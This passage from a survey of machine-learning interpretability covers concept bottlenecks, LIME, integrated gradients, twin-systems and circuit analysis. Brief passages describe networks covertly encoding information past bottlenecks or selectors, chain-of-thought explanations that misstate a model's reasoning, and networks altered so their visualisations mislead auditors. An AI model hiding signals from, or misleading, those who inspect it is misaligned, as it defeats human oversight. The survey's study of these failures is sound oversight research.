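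A bottleneck can hide information, however. The concept values are decimals, and if developers train both networks together, the first can encode extra information in them. It might output 0.93 for cloudy lungs from one hospital and 0.97 for those from another, and the second network could learn to tell them apart. The radiologist would see "yes" for "cloudy patch" both times. Rounding every concept to yes or no prevents most of this, since ten concepts then allow only 1,024 combinations.

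Rounding also worsens the loss of accuracy that a strict bottleneck often causes. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that this loss occurs because the bottleneck discards useful information that the chosen concepts don't cover. Some designs therefore add a side channel that carries information past the concepts. They train the network to rely on it as little as possible, because the concepts explain less of the network's output when the side channel contributes more.

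### Models that select their words

For text, developers can build a model from a selector, which reads the whole text and picks some of its words, and a classifier, which receives only those words. Given "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", the selector might pick "acting" and "superb". Training penalises wrong labels and long selections, much as CORELS penalises extra rules.

Giving the classifier only selected words is a stronger form of explanation than highlighting words afterwards, because the classifier cannot have used a word it never received. But this explains only which words the classifier was given. If the classifier is a deep network, nobody can follow how it combined them.

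The selector can also signal the label through its choice of words. Because it reads the entire review, it could predict the label itself, then pass on "the" for positive reviews and "is" for negative ones. The classifier would do well, but the selected words would explain nothing. That pattern is easy to spot, but a selector that predicts "positive" for a bad reason and then passes on "superb" would look sensible. Using a separate classifier that has never trained with the selector would make such signals harder to set up, though it wouldn't reveal why the selector chose those words.

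### Language models

Writing text is a much harder target than labelling it. Gao and colleagues sort the attempts to make language models interpretable by design into five groups:

| Group | What designers do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Build the model from operations with a clear mathematical meaning | Less flexible, slower to train |
| Concept alignment | Tie internal values to concepts people understand | May lose information or need labelled concepts |
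| Representational decomposability | Keep different factors, such as word senses, in separate vectors | Hard to enforce without extra supervision |
| Explicit modularisation | Send each token to a few specialised parts, known as experts | Choosing between experts complicates training |
| Latent sparsity induction | Train the model to use few connections or few active values | Harder to train, sometimes less capable |

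People can follow only part of how the Backpack model, from the third group, works. It stores several fixed vectors for every word, each standing for one sense, so "bank" might have one related to rivers and another to money. To predict the next word, it adds up the sense vectors of the words so far, each multiplied by a weight. An ordinary transformer's final vector is also a sum, but its terms change with the context, whereas the sense vectors stay the same, so a researcher can look up what each one contributes and edit it. However, a network computes the weights from the whole text, so someone can see that the model used the river sense of "bank" without being able to follow why.

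Experts have a similar limit. We can easily record which expert handled a token, but in standard models the system that assigns tokens is designed mainly to spread the work evenly, so an expert need not have a recognisable speciality. The last group includes weight-sparse transformers, which belong with attempts to reverse-engineer networks.

Gao and colleagues call a design intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the result. This standard is weaker than Rudin's because a model can meet it while much of its computation stays opaque. Gao and colleagues even include designs with side channels. They also warn that a sparse model isn't necessarily clear, because a rarely active feature may still respond to several unrelated things.

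### Models too large to read

A model's readable form doesn't help much if there is too much to read. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for its 200 species, and Chen and colleagues improved its accuracy by adding together the scores of three such networks, which have 6,000 prototypes in total. Rudin replies that a large model can still give a small explanation for each decision. That is true, and such an explanation may be all a patient needs, but a regulator who wants to know how the model behaves in general would have to go through all of the prototypes.

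Developers can limit a model's complexity in advance. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* considers only rule-based models with fewer than ten logical steps, so that doctors can assess them on the spot.

Even small models can mislead a reader. Suppose a decision tree splits patients first by whether they are over 60 and then by whether they smoke, and labels smokers high-risk on both branches. Someone who reads the path for a 65-year-old smoker would conclude that she is high-risk because she is over 60 and smokes, although smoking alone is enough. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations read off trees and rule lists can contain any number of such unnecessary conditions, and recommends having a program remove them. Interpretable models can therefore need explanation methods too, but for trees and rule lists, a program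 can find the minimal reasons quickly and guarantee that they are correct.

### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that models people can follow are generally less accurate, although many researchers assume they are. She says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful features. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did as well as black boxes, and an additive model from her team won a prize.

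Rudin also has a theory about why this happens. A limited set of data usually can't single out one best model, so many different models fit it about equally well. She calls this collection of models the Rashomon set, and argues that if it is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a suspicion and doesn't claim to have shown it for every field. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that object recognition has a short description, which suggests that the set may not include a simple model for images.

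EBMs do well on several standard tables. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce these AUCs from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that provides the EBM:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost (black box) | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.907 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The developers of a method tend to choose comparisons that suit it, but other studies agree at least in part. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) report that Kruschel and colleagues found strong evidence against the trade-off in a study focused on additive models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues also compared 16 interpretable methods across 216 datasets, but only with one another. Their tests therefore don't measure any gap to black boxes, but they show that the choice among interpretable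 models matters. EBMs were among the best at predicting numbers, while no method was consistently best at classification. Models designed to be as compact as possible took significantly longer to train.

The simplest models can be much less accurate than black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven tabular datasets by macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight and has a maximum of 1. On five of the datasets, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.05 of the best black box. On the other two, it was behind by 0.10 and 0.19. The comparison doesn't include an EBM, which might have narrowed those gaps. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models fall short when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. Adding a term for each pair of inputs helps, but these terms can't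 represent a pattern that appears only when three or more inputs combine.

For images, Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the ordinary networks it was built from, using photographs cropped to the bird:

| Underlying network | Ordinary version | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
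| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

ProtoPNet improved accuracy with the two weakest networks and lowered it by up to 3.5 percentage points with the others. On cropped photographs, three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8%, close to the best competing models. On full photographs, with the bird's location unmarked, a combination of three reached 80.8%, while the best competing model in the comparison reached 86.5%.

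Rudin conceded that prototype networks were harder to train than ordinary ones. Zhu and colleagues' method avoids some of that difficulty because it clusters the features of an existing model instead of learning prototypes from scratch. However, the bird results come from networks of the 2010s, so they don't show how much accuracy today's much larger vision models would lose by using prototypes.

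Even less is known about language models. Gao and colleagues think interpretability and performance can go together, but they report that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale. It is still unclear whether the designs would work with many billions of parameters, so a hospital that wants an assistant to summarise patient records can't yet count on finding an interpretable one of similar quality.

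If a model people can follow is less accurate, someone has to decide whether to accept the loss. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. That argument is hard to dispute when the results come from patients, but it is weaker when they are test scores, because a hidden fault can raise a score, as the pneumonia networks showed. Rudin adds that a score on fixed data doesn't reflect what developers learn from a model they can read. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions significantly.

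Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This rule would be easier to enforce, and hospitals and courts could see how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by using a model they could follow.

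## The view that an accurate network can be explained afterwards

Many developers keep the most accurate network they have and use a separate method to explain its outputs. A post-hoc explanation leaves the network and its accuracy unchanged, whereas using a prototype network instead sometimes lowers accuracy. A hospital can explain a classifier it has already tested, or one it bought from another company. It can also give doctors and engineers different explanations of the same output without retraining the classifier. There may be no interpretable alternative to large language models yet.

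Supporters of this view accept that nobody can follow the network's whole computation. They want an explanation to correctly answer a narrower question, such as which words mattered or which past cases the network treats as similar. Rudin objects that the reader can't tell when the answer is wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how often each method gives a wrong answer.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any classifier. To explain why a sentiment classifier labels "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" positive, LIME makes many copies of the sentence with random words deleted and records the classifier's probability of "positive" for each. It then fits a linear model to these results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and uses the model's weights as the explanation.

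Suppose only "thin" and "superb" vary and all four versions count equally. The best linear fit gives "superb" a weight of 0.525 and "thin" a weight of −0.225:

| Words kept | Network's probability of "positive" | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| "superb" only | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| "thin" only | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The linear model is slightly wrong every time because each word's effect on the network depends on the other word. For images, LIME hides patches instead of deleting words.

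### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, uses the network's internal calculations. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. Multiplying each input by its gradient at that point may not give contributions that add up to the output. For F = x₁ · x₂ at the input (2, 3), the output is 6 and the gradients are 3 and 2. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 6 and 6, which add up to 12, twice the output.

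The method instead averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

contribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With the baseline (0, 0), the line passes through the points (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, so x₁ contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ contributes 3 × 1 = 3. The contributions sum to 6, which is exactly the difference between the output and the baseline's output. The method guarantees this match for deep networks too. However, the contributions depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always contributes zero, even if the network relied on a dark patch.

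### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, explains convolutional networks. It starts from the maps that the last convolutional layer produces, each of which marks where one learned pattern occurs. For each map, it averages the gradients of the chosen class's score to get a single weight, then combines the maps:

heat at a position = ReLU(weight 1 × map 1 + weight 2 × map 2 + …)

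Suppose that for the class "dog", a map of pointed ears has a weight of 2 and a map of feathers has a weight of −1. At a position where the ear map is 3 and the feather map is 1, the heat is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the heatmap shows only evidence for the class. The maps are coarse, often 7 by 7 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so each value covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

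### Attention weights and written reasons

A transformer already computes how much information each token receives from the others, so developers can display these attention weights as an explanation with almost no extra computation. If "superb" has a weight of 0.6 and "thin" has a weight of 0.1 at the position that produces the label, the display highlights "superb". But a transformer has many layers, usually with several sets of attention weights in each, so developers have to choose one set or average them. The weights also don't show whether a word pushed the label towards positive or negative, and researchers dispute how faithful they are.

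A network can also generate explanations as text. Developers may train it on explanations that people wrote for the same task, or ask a language model why it gave an answer. Many language models also produce a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the answer. Written explanations are easy to read and can express what a highlighted word can't, such as "superb acting outweighs a thin plot". But they can sound plausible without accurately describing how the network reached its answer.

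### Twin-systems

A doctor may justify a diagnosis by recalling an earlier patient with the same symptoms. Case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI, works similarly. A program stores past cases with their outcomes, finds those most like a new case (the query) and uses them to predict the query's outcome. It usually finds them with a nearest-neighbour search, which measures the distance from the query to every stored case and keeps the closest few.

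Mark Keane and Eoin Kenny of University College Dublin pair such a program with a neural network and call the combination a twin-system. In their standard example, a network predicts the price of a house, and its twin explains the prediction by showing similar houses with similar prices.

They published two main papers on the idea in 2019, with their names in opposite orders. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) reports experiments on how to find the cases. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) is a survey of earlier systems, and it defines a twin-system by five conditions:

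1. The system combines a neural network with a case-based technique because its users need both accuracy and interpretability.
2. The two run side by side as separate modules.
3. Both use the same dataset.
4. A description of what the network has learned, usually weights for the features, guides the search for similar cases.
5. The network makes the predictions, and the case-based module explains them.

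The last condition excludes many systems that combine the same two techniques. If a network only extracts features and a nearest-neighbour search makes the prediction, the cases don't explain the network's output.

For the survey, Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results, selected 379 papers for a closer look and read 90 in full. They found 34 papers on true twin-systems, which described only 21 unique systems. They report, under the heading "The Embarrassment of User Testing", that fewer than five papers included adequate user tests of whether the cases made models easier to interpret.

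### Earlier versions of the idea

Keane and Kenny trace the first true twin-systems to two groups that published independently in 1999. At the Korean Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, Shin and Park paired a small neural network with a case-based system. They first used the pair to predict yields in semiconductor manufacturing. They weighted each feature in the search by how much the network relied on it. One of their measures, sensitivity, sets a feature to zero in every training case and averages the change in the network's output. This gives one set of weights for all queries.

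The Korean group later calculated separate weights for each query and got much better matches. But they had to train a network to produce those weights, so the technique couldn't explain an existing network's predictions. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019), a short overview also by Keane and Kenny, says that most of the Korean research had no controlled user tests, although the researchers reported that expert users were satisfied.

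In the other 1999 paper, Caruana and colleagues used a network to predict deaths from pneumonia, the same task in which Caruana's team later examined the asthma rule. To explain a prediction, they compared the values in the network's hidden layer for the new patient with those for every patient in the training data, and showed the closest match. They didn't report detailed results or user trials.

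In 2005, Nugent and Cunningham found a way to get separate weights for each query from an ordinary network. They altered the query slightly many times, recorded the network's outputs and fitted a linear model, whose weights guided the search for similar cases. LIME used essentially the same method eleven years later, but it shows people the weights.

Nugent's group also questioned whether the most similar case is always the best explanation. Suppose a network predicts that a man who has drunk five beers is over the legal alcohol limit. A man who was over the limit after four beers is more convincing evidence than an equally similar man who was over it after six. The group therefore looked for cases nearer the boundary between the two outcomes.

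### How COLE finds similar cases

Kenny and Keane's method, Contributions Oriented Local Explanations (COLE), looks for cases whose features made similar contributions to the output, even if the features differ.

Suppose a linear model predicts house prices in hundreds of thousands of dollars. It multiplies a location rating by 3 and the number of windows by 0.1, then adds the results. The owner of a house with a location rating of 2 and 8 windows wants to know why the model values it at $680,000. The system can show her house A or house B:

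| | Location, windows | Contributions | Predicted price | Distance by features | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her house | (2, 8) | (6, 0.8) | 6.8 | – | – |
| House A | (2, 2) | (6, 0.2) | 6.2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| House B | (3, 8) | (9, 0.8) | 9.8 | 1 | 3 |

A search on the raw features returns B, which has the same number of windows but costs $300,000 more. A search on the contributions returns A, because A is in the same location and the number of windows hardly affects the price.

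In a linear model, multiplying each feature difference by the feature's weight would give the same result. A deep network has no fixed weight for each feature, so COLE uses an attribution method to estimate each feature's contribution for the query and every training case. Kenny and Keane tried integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, and found that DeepLIFT worked best. The last two methods pass contributions backwards from the output through the layers.

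Comparing contributions pixel by pixel would make little sense for images, so COLE compares features from a later layer, after the convolutional layers have turned the image into a list of, say, 128 numbers. According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021), most other methods that explain by example compare how strongly such features respond to the image, known as their activations. COLE also takes account of how much each response counted towards the predicted class.

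The method is fast enough for ordinary use. A laptop took just under two hours to process the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and this step is needed only once. For each new image, computing the contributions then took less than 30 seconds, and finding similar cases took less than 0.05 seconds. A software library from DEEL, a research project on dependable AI, includes a version of COLE that works with more networks and attribution methods.

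Matching cases by their contributions can pair cases that don't look similar to people. In the earlier example F = x₁ · x₂, integrated gradients gives each input half of the product. The inputs (2, 3) and (6, 1) therefore both have contributions of 3 and 3, and COLE would treat them as perfect matches. That may accurately describe how the model treats them, but a person who sees only the features could find the comparison baffling. Keane and Kenny accept that a twin-system works only if the cases have a fairly simple relationship to the query and the user knows enough about the subject to see it.

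### How often the twin agrees with the network

Kenny and Keane compared methods by using the nearest cases to predict a label for each test case and measuring how often that label matched the network's. An agreement of 0.990 means the labels matched for 99% of test cases.

On seven tabular datasets, COLE with DeepLIFT had a mean agreement of 0.990, compared with 0.911 for an unweighted search. Weighting raised agreement from 0.812 to 1.000 on Connect-4, a collection of board-game positions, but only from 0.987 to 0.991 on census data used to predict income. Nugent and Cunningham's approach, which Kenny and Keane ran with LIME's software, averaged 0.933, slightly below the Korean group's sensitivity measure at 0.944.

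Kenny and Keane also ran five tests on three collections of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. Here they compared COLE with an unweighted search on the network's activations:

| Images | Features compared | Unweighted search | COLE with DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 128 | 0.952 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.811 | 0.997 |
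| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.783 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, using a network of 572 layers to extract features | 1,000 | 0.705 | 0.984 |
| Mean | | 0.849 | 0.996 |

These results are good evidence for using contributions to search for similar cases, but they came from favourable conditions. Kenny and Keane chose datasets on which an unweighted search was relatively inaccurate, so that better weights would make a visible difference. They also removed every training case that the network misclassified.

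They had a sensible reason for removing those cases. Suppose the network misreads a training photograph of a cat as a dog. It may also label a similar new photograph "dog", while the nearest case, the training photograph, is labelled "cat". The test would count this as a disagreement even though the search found the right photograph. Kenny and Keane report that agreement was lower when they kept such cases, though the ranking of the methods hardly changed. They don't give the lower figures, so 0.990 and 0.996 don't estimate how a twin would perform with all its training data.

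Some of the agreement also comes from how COLE works. When there are more than two classes, it calculates each case's contributions to the class the network predicted for it. Two cases with different predictions therefore have contributions to different outputs, which tends to place them further apart. Keane and colleagues say the method has the effect of finding neighbours with the same predicted class as the query. This may be one reason COLE with DeepLIFT reached 1.000 on all three tabular datasets with more than two classes but only 0.967 to 0.991 on the four with two classes.

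COLE needs the network to compute the contributions for each new case, so even a twin that always agreed with the network couldn't replace it, although Rudin says a perfect imitation could. This dependence also limits what the twin explains, because the owner of the house can see which houses the system treats as similar but not the calculation inside the network that makes them similar. COLE shares this weakness with ProtoPNet, and it also inherits any errors in the attribution method.

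Keane and colleagues say that twins have an advantage over LIME because a single twin can represent the whole network. Its nearest-neighbour search can follow a curved boundary between classes, which a linear model can't do. This advantage concerns accuracy, and it doesn't give people a global explanation of how the network behaves, because nobody could take one in by looking through 60,000 training images.

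Agreement also does not measure whether the cases are a good explanation. A search could return three cases that have the right label but that nobody would recognise as similar to the query. Kenny and Keane make this distinction and describe their approach as much closer to justification than to transparency. They left the question of explanatory value to later user studies.

### A 6 that the network read as a 0

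Kenny and Keane illustrate the approach with a handwritten 6 that the network labelled 0. The three nearest training cases are all labelled 0 but look like sixes. Kenny and Keane conclude that the error was reasonable, since the network had learned from zeros that looked like sixes.

A developer can use this information to check whether the three images really are untidy zeros or were mislabelled. She can then correct any wrong labels and retrain the network. A heatmap over the 6 would have shown her which strokes mattered but would not have led her to the training data.

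However, finding similar training images doesn't prove that they caused the error. The network might have made the same mistake without those three, because thousands of other zeros also shaped its weights. To find out, the developer would have to remove the three images, retrain the network and test it on the same 6.

The search can also show what might have decided the label. For a correctly labelled 4, Kenny and Keane used a heatmap as well as similar cases. The heatmap marked the gap at the top of the digit as the most important feature. The nearest case from a different class was a 9, in which a line closes that gap, so comparing the two shows the reader a distinction that three more 4s could not.

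### Text, counterfactuals and parts of images

In 2021, Kenny and Keane extended their approach to text classifiers built on the transformer BERT. For the review with the thin plot and superb acting, the explanation might be a training review labelled "positive", such as "A weak script, rescued by a wonderful cast". The reader sees a complete thought, in which praise outweighs a complaint, and doesn't have to reconstruct it from highlighted words. But if the two reviews also have similar lengths or come from the same website, she can't tell from the example whether the network relied on that similarity instead.

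Keane and colleagues have widened the definition of a twin-system to include other kinds of explanation. They imagine a network that predicts a farm will grow 23 tons of grass next week. A factual explanation points to a past week with similar weather and fertiliser use, when the farm grew 22.5 tons. A counterfactual might be that doubling the fertiliser would raise the yield to 28 tons. A semi-factual describes a change that would make no difference, such as doubling the fertiliser and still growing 23 tons. The farmer could use a semi-factual like this to avoid wasting money and polluting the land.

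Past cases can help make counterfactuals realistic. Keane and Smyth's method first finds pairs of cases in the dataset that differ in at most two features but have different outcomes. It then takes the pair closest to the query and applies the same kind of change to the query. Because the new values come from real cases, this avoids some impossible suggestions, such as a house with 2.7 bathrooms.

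People shown example images still have to guess which part of them matters. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) presents two ways to mark that part. One uses an activation map, a kind of heatmap related to Grad-CAM, to find the most important region of the new image. It then searches the 50 nearest training images for the most similar region, ignoring regions that mattered little to the network's output for the training image. The user sees both images with a box around the matching parts.

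The other method divides images into patches and also works for networks that aren't convolutional. The researchers used LIME to choose the patches in the new image but needed a faster technique for the training images, because they estimated LIME would take more than a year to process all of ImageNet. In one example, the network labelled a zebra as a fence. The highlighted parts suggested that it had learned to associate blue backgrounds and grassy fields with fences. Whole example images might not have revealed this shortcut.

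Kenny, Delaney and Keane also checked whether the highlighted regions in the training images mattered. They covered those regions, trained the network further and measured its accuracy on new images. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy fell to 46% when they covered the highlighted regions, compared with 62% when they covered random ones. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, with accuracies of about 66% and 68%. They advise caution because the test measures a retrained network, not the original one.

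### How examples affect people's judgments

Ford, Kenny and Keane then tested example-based explanations on people in *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), using two experiments with 349 participants in total. Participants saw handwritten digits with a network's labels and rated how correct each label was from 1 to 5. Some also saw similar training examples that the twin-system had found.

The examples changed how people rated the network's errors but not how they rated its correct labels. In both experiments, errors seemed less wrong to people who had seen examples, although they still recognised them as errors. The examples did not change how much people trusted the network, but trust fell once its error rate exceeded 4%.

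Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, report three user studies with error rates from 3% to 60%. They also found that examples made errors seem "less incorrect" without improving trust. The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be, because the same group did both, using the same kind of task and the same collection of digits.

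Almost everyone can read a handwritten 6, so participants in these studies could easily judge the labels. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, also tested people on unfamiliar digits. They showed 96 English speakers a set of ordinary digits and a set in Kannada, an Indian script. Before each set, participants saw a reference image of every digit in it. They then rated the network's label for each test image, which always appeared with three similar training examples.

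| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct labels | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of errors | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Errors that participants identified | 77% | 43% |
| Average helpfulness of examples for errors | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The percentages leave out neutral ratings, so when participants took a clear position on an error in Kannada, they judged the wrong label to be right more often than not. They spent about 15 seconds on an error in either script, so they didn't compensate for their lack of knowledge by looking longer.

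Participants rated the examples fairly helpful even when they missed errors. Ford and Keane suggest that the explanation can mislead people in this setting. But every participant saw examples, so the study can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them. The difference between 77% and 43% measures the effect of familiarity with the digits. The study also included far more errors than people would normally encounter. Of its 42 labels, 18 were wrong, whereas the network was about 96% accurate.

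Kenny, Delaney and Keane tested whether marking the relevant parts changes people's judgments of photographs. Their 163 participants rated 24 misclassified images and 8 correctly classified ones. Every image came with an example, and half of the errors also had boxes around the matching parts. The boxes had no effect on ratings of errors that people confidently recognised, which averaged 1.37 with boxes and 1.38 without. For four ambiguous errors in one of the two sets of images, the average rose from 2.83 without boxes to 3.04 with them.

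One ambiguous image showed a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". The box marked a lemon, so people could see that the network had responded to something in the image. The researchers therefore think the higher ratings were appropriate and call the effect calibration.

The evidence for that effect is weak. The researchers separated the ambiguous errors from the others only after they had seen the ratings, and they used a one-sided test, which makes it easier to reach statistical significance. The result depends on four images. Confirming it would require a new study that defined ambiguity in advance.

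### Help or false reassurance

It is reasonable to call the explanation helpful in the pot pie example. The photograph does contain lemons, which ImageNet's single correct label leaves out. Someone who learns what the network responded to has good reason to judge its answer less harshly.

The digits are different because each has only one right label. Learning that the network has seen zeros that look like sixes can make its mistake understandable, but it doesn't make the label more correct. Participants had to rate correctness, and the examples led them to rate wrong labels as more correct. Some people may have used the scale to express that an error was understandable. Even so, the studies of digits don't show that examples help people notice errors.

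Twin-systems raise a further concern because COLE almost always finds cases with the same label that the network predicted. If an X-ray classifier wrongly reports pneumonia, a doctor will therefore see earlier X-rays labelled "pneumonia", just as she would if it were right. She can notice the mistake only if the examples look different from her patient's X-ray, and seeing that difference requires expertise that participants lacked with Kannada digits. An experienced radiologist may well have it, but none of these studies tested radiologists.

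Even a perfect match can mislead when the data are flawed. Suppose the pneumonia network from the 1990s had recommended sending an asthmatic patient home, and a twin-system had explained this by showing three similar asthmatics who survived. The cases would have been real, and they might have represented the network's reasons accurately. But unless the records showed that those patients had been in intensive care, the cases would have made a dangerous recommendation look safe.

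It might help if the system showed the nearest case with a different label, as Kenny and Keane did with the 4 and the 9, so that a doctor sees evidence on both sides. Bayrak and Bach, in *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations*, also combine the two kinds of evidence in a twin-system. The system could also keep the training cases that Kenny and Keane removed for their tests. If the network misclassified two of the five most similar patients, the doctor would have a concrete reason to doubt its output for the current patient. Whether doctors would act on such a warning remains to be tested.

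Examples seem more immediately useful to developers, who know the true labels and are looking for the causes of errors. They can trace a misread 6 to doubtful training images, or a zebra labelled as a fence to its background. They can also inspect the original data freely. Patients and loan applicants usually can't, because the similar cases are other people's records, which a hospital or lender would have to anonymize before showing to anyone else.

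## The view that interpretability means reverse-engineering the network

Heatmaps and similar methods show what a network responded to, but they don't explain its calculation. Some researchers think people understand a network only when they can describe that calculation. These researchers compare the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sets out what such a description would contain. A feature is something the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's snout. It corresponds to a direction in a layer's values, meaning a particular combination of neurons or sometimes a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. To confirm that they have identified a feature or circuit correctly, researchers change its values inside the network and check whether the output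 changes as they predicted.

Olah and colleagues also proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, so work on one network would help with the next. They called all these claims speculative.

### What "mechanistic" means

Researchers call this approach mechanistic interpretability, but they disagree about what the name covers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe four uses in *Mechanistic?*. In the strictest, the term covers only work that identifies causal steps inside the network. For example, language models can continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B" because parts of their attention layers, known as induction heads, locate an earlier "A" and attend to whatever followed it. A looser use covers any study of a network's weights or internal values, whether or not it tests causes. Some people use the term for the work of one research community, and others for all interpretability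 research on language models.

The confusion comes from the field's history. Olah coined the term to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which were then the dominant way to explain image classifiers but were already being criticized. The term first appeared publicly in 2020, and his group turned to language models in 2021. Other researchers had been studying the neurons and attention of such models for years, but many newcomers came from outside that field. They often worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and they shared their results mainly on blogs and forums. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing known methods. The newcomers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Barez and colleagues now count work from as early as 1986 as part of the field's history.

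A hospital can't assume that a "mechanistic" study of its X-ray classifier tested what causes the classifier's diagnoses. The study might show that some internal value is higher for images from a particular hospital without showing that this value affects the diagnosis.

### Curve detectors in an image classifier

Olah and colleagues' main examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They used feature visualisation, which keeps the network's weights fixed and repeatedly adjusts an image to make one neuron respond more strongly. For some neurons in an early layer, the resulting images showed curves at a particular angle.

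The researchers then tested whether those neurons detect curves. The photographs that activated them most contained curves at the expected angle. Artificial images of curves also activated them, but straight lines and sharp corners did not activate them strongly. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph, one neuron's response faded and the response of the neuron for the next angle grew.

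The weights supported the same conclusion. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and its strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so a piece of curve in any of those places raises its output. In later layers, neurons for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as inputs. Finally, the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand according to this account. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the new network's curve neurons responded much like the originals across a range of sizes and angles.

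The hand-built copy is strong evidence for the account of the weights, because a badly mistaken account would be unlikely to produce a copy that works. But Olah and colleagues couldn't explain many of the smaller weights, and they couldn't rule out that something else occasionally activates the same neurons.

Circuits also exist for whole objects. According to *Zoom In*, image classifiers fairly consistently detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two, which lets them recognise a dog facing either way.

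Feature visualisation is less reliable by itself. It produces the image that activates a neuron most, which may not resemble any real photograph. The image for a dog-head neuron in InceptionV1, for example, had impossible geometry. In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues showed that a network can be altered so that its visualisations show unrelated patterns while it still classifies ordinary photographs as before. An auditor who distrusts a supplier therefore can't rely on these images alone. She would also need to see which real images activate the neuron and test what happens when she changes its value.

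### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons don't have one clear meaning. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It isn't detecting a subtle property they share, since a visualisation of the neuron shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. These neurons make circuits hard to read because, if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

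The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has only two values but represents three concepts as the following directions:

| Concept | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Snow | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer can detect a cat by applying ReLU to the first value. A photograph of a cat gives 1, while a car or snow gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. It can detect cars and snow in the same way by using their directions. But if a photograph contains all three, their values add up to (0, 0), as if it contained none of them. Superposition therefore works only because most concepts are absent from most inputs.

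A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It converts the layer's values into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original values from that list. A common way to train it is to minimise

error in the rebuilt values + λ × sum of the feature strengths

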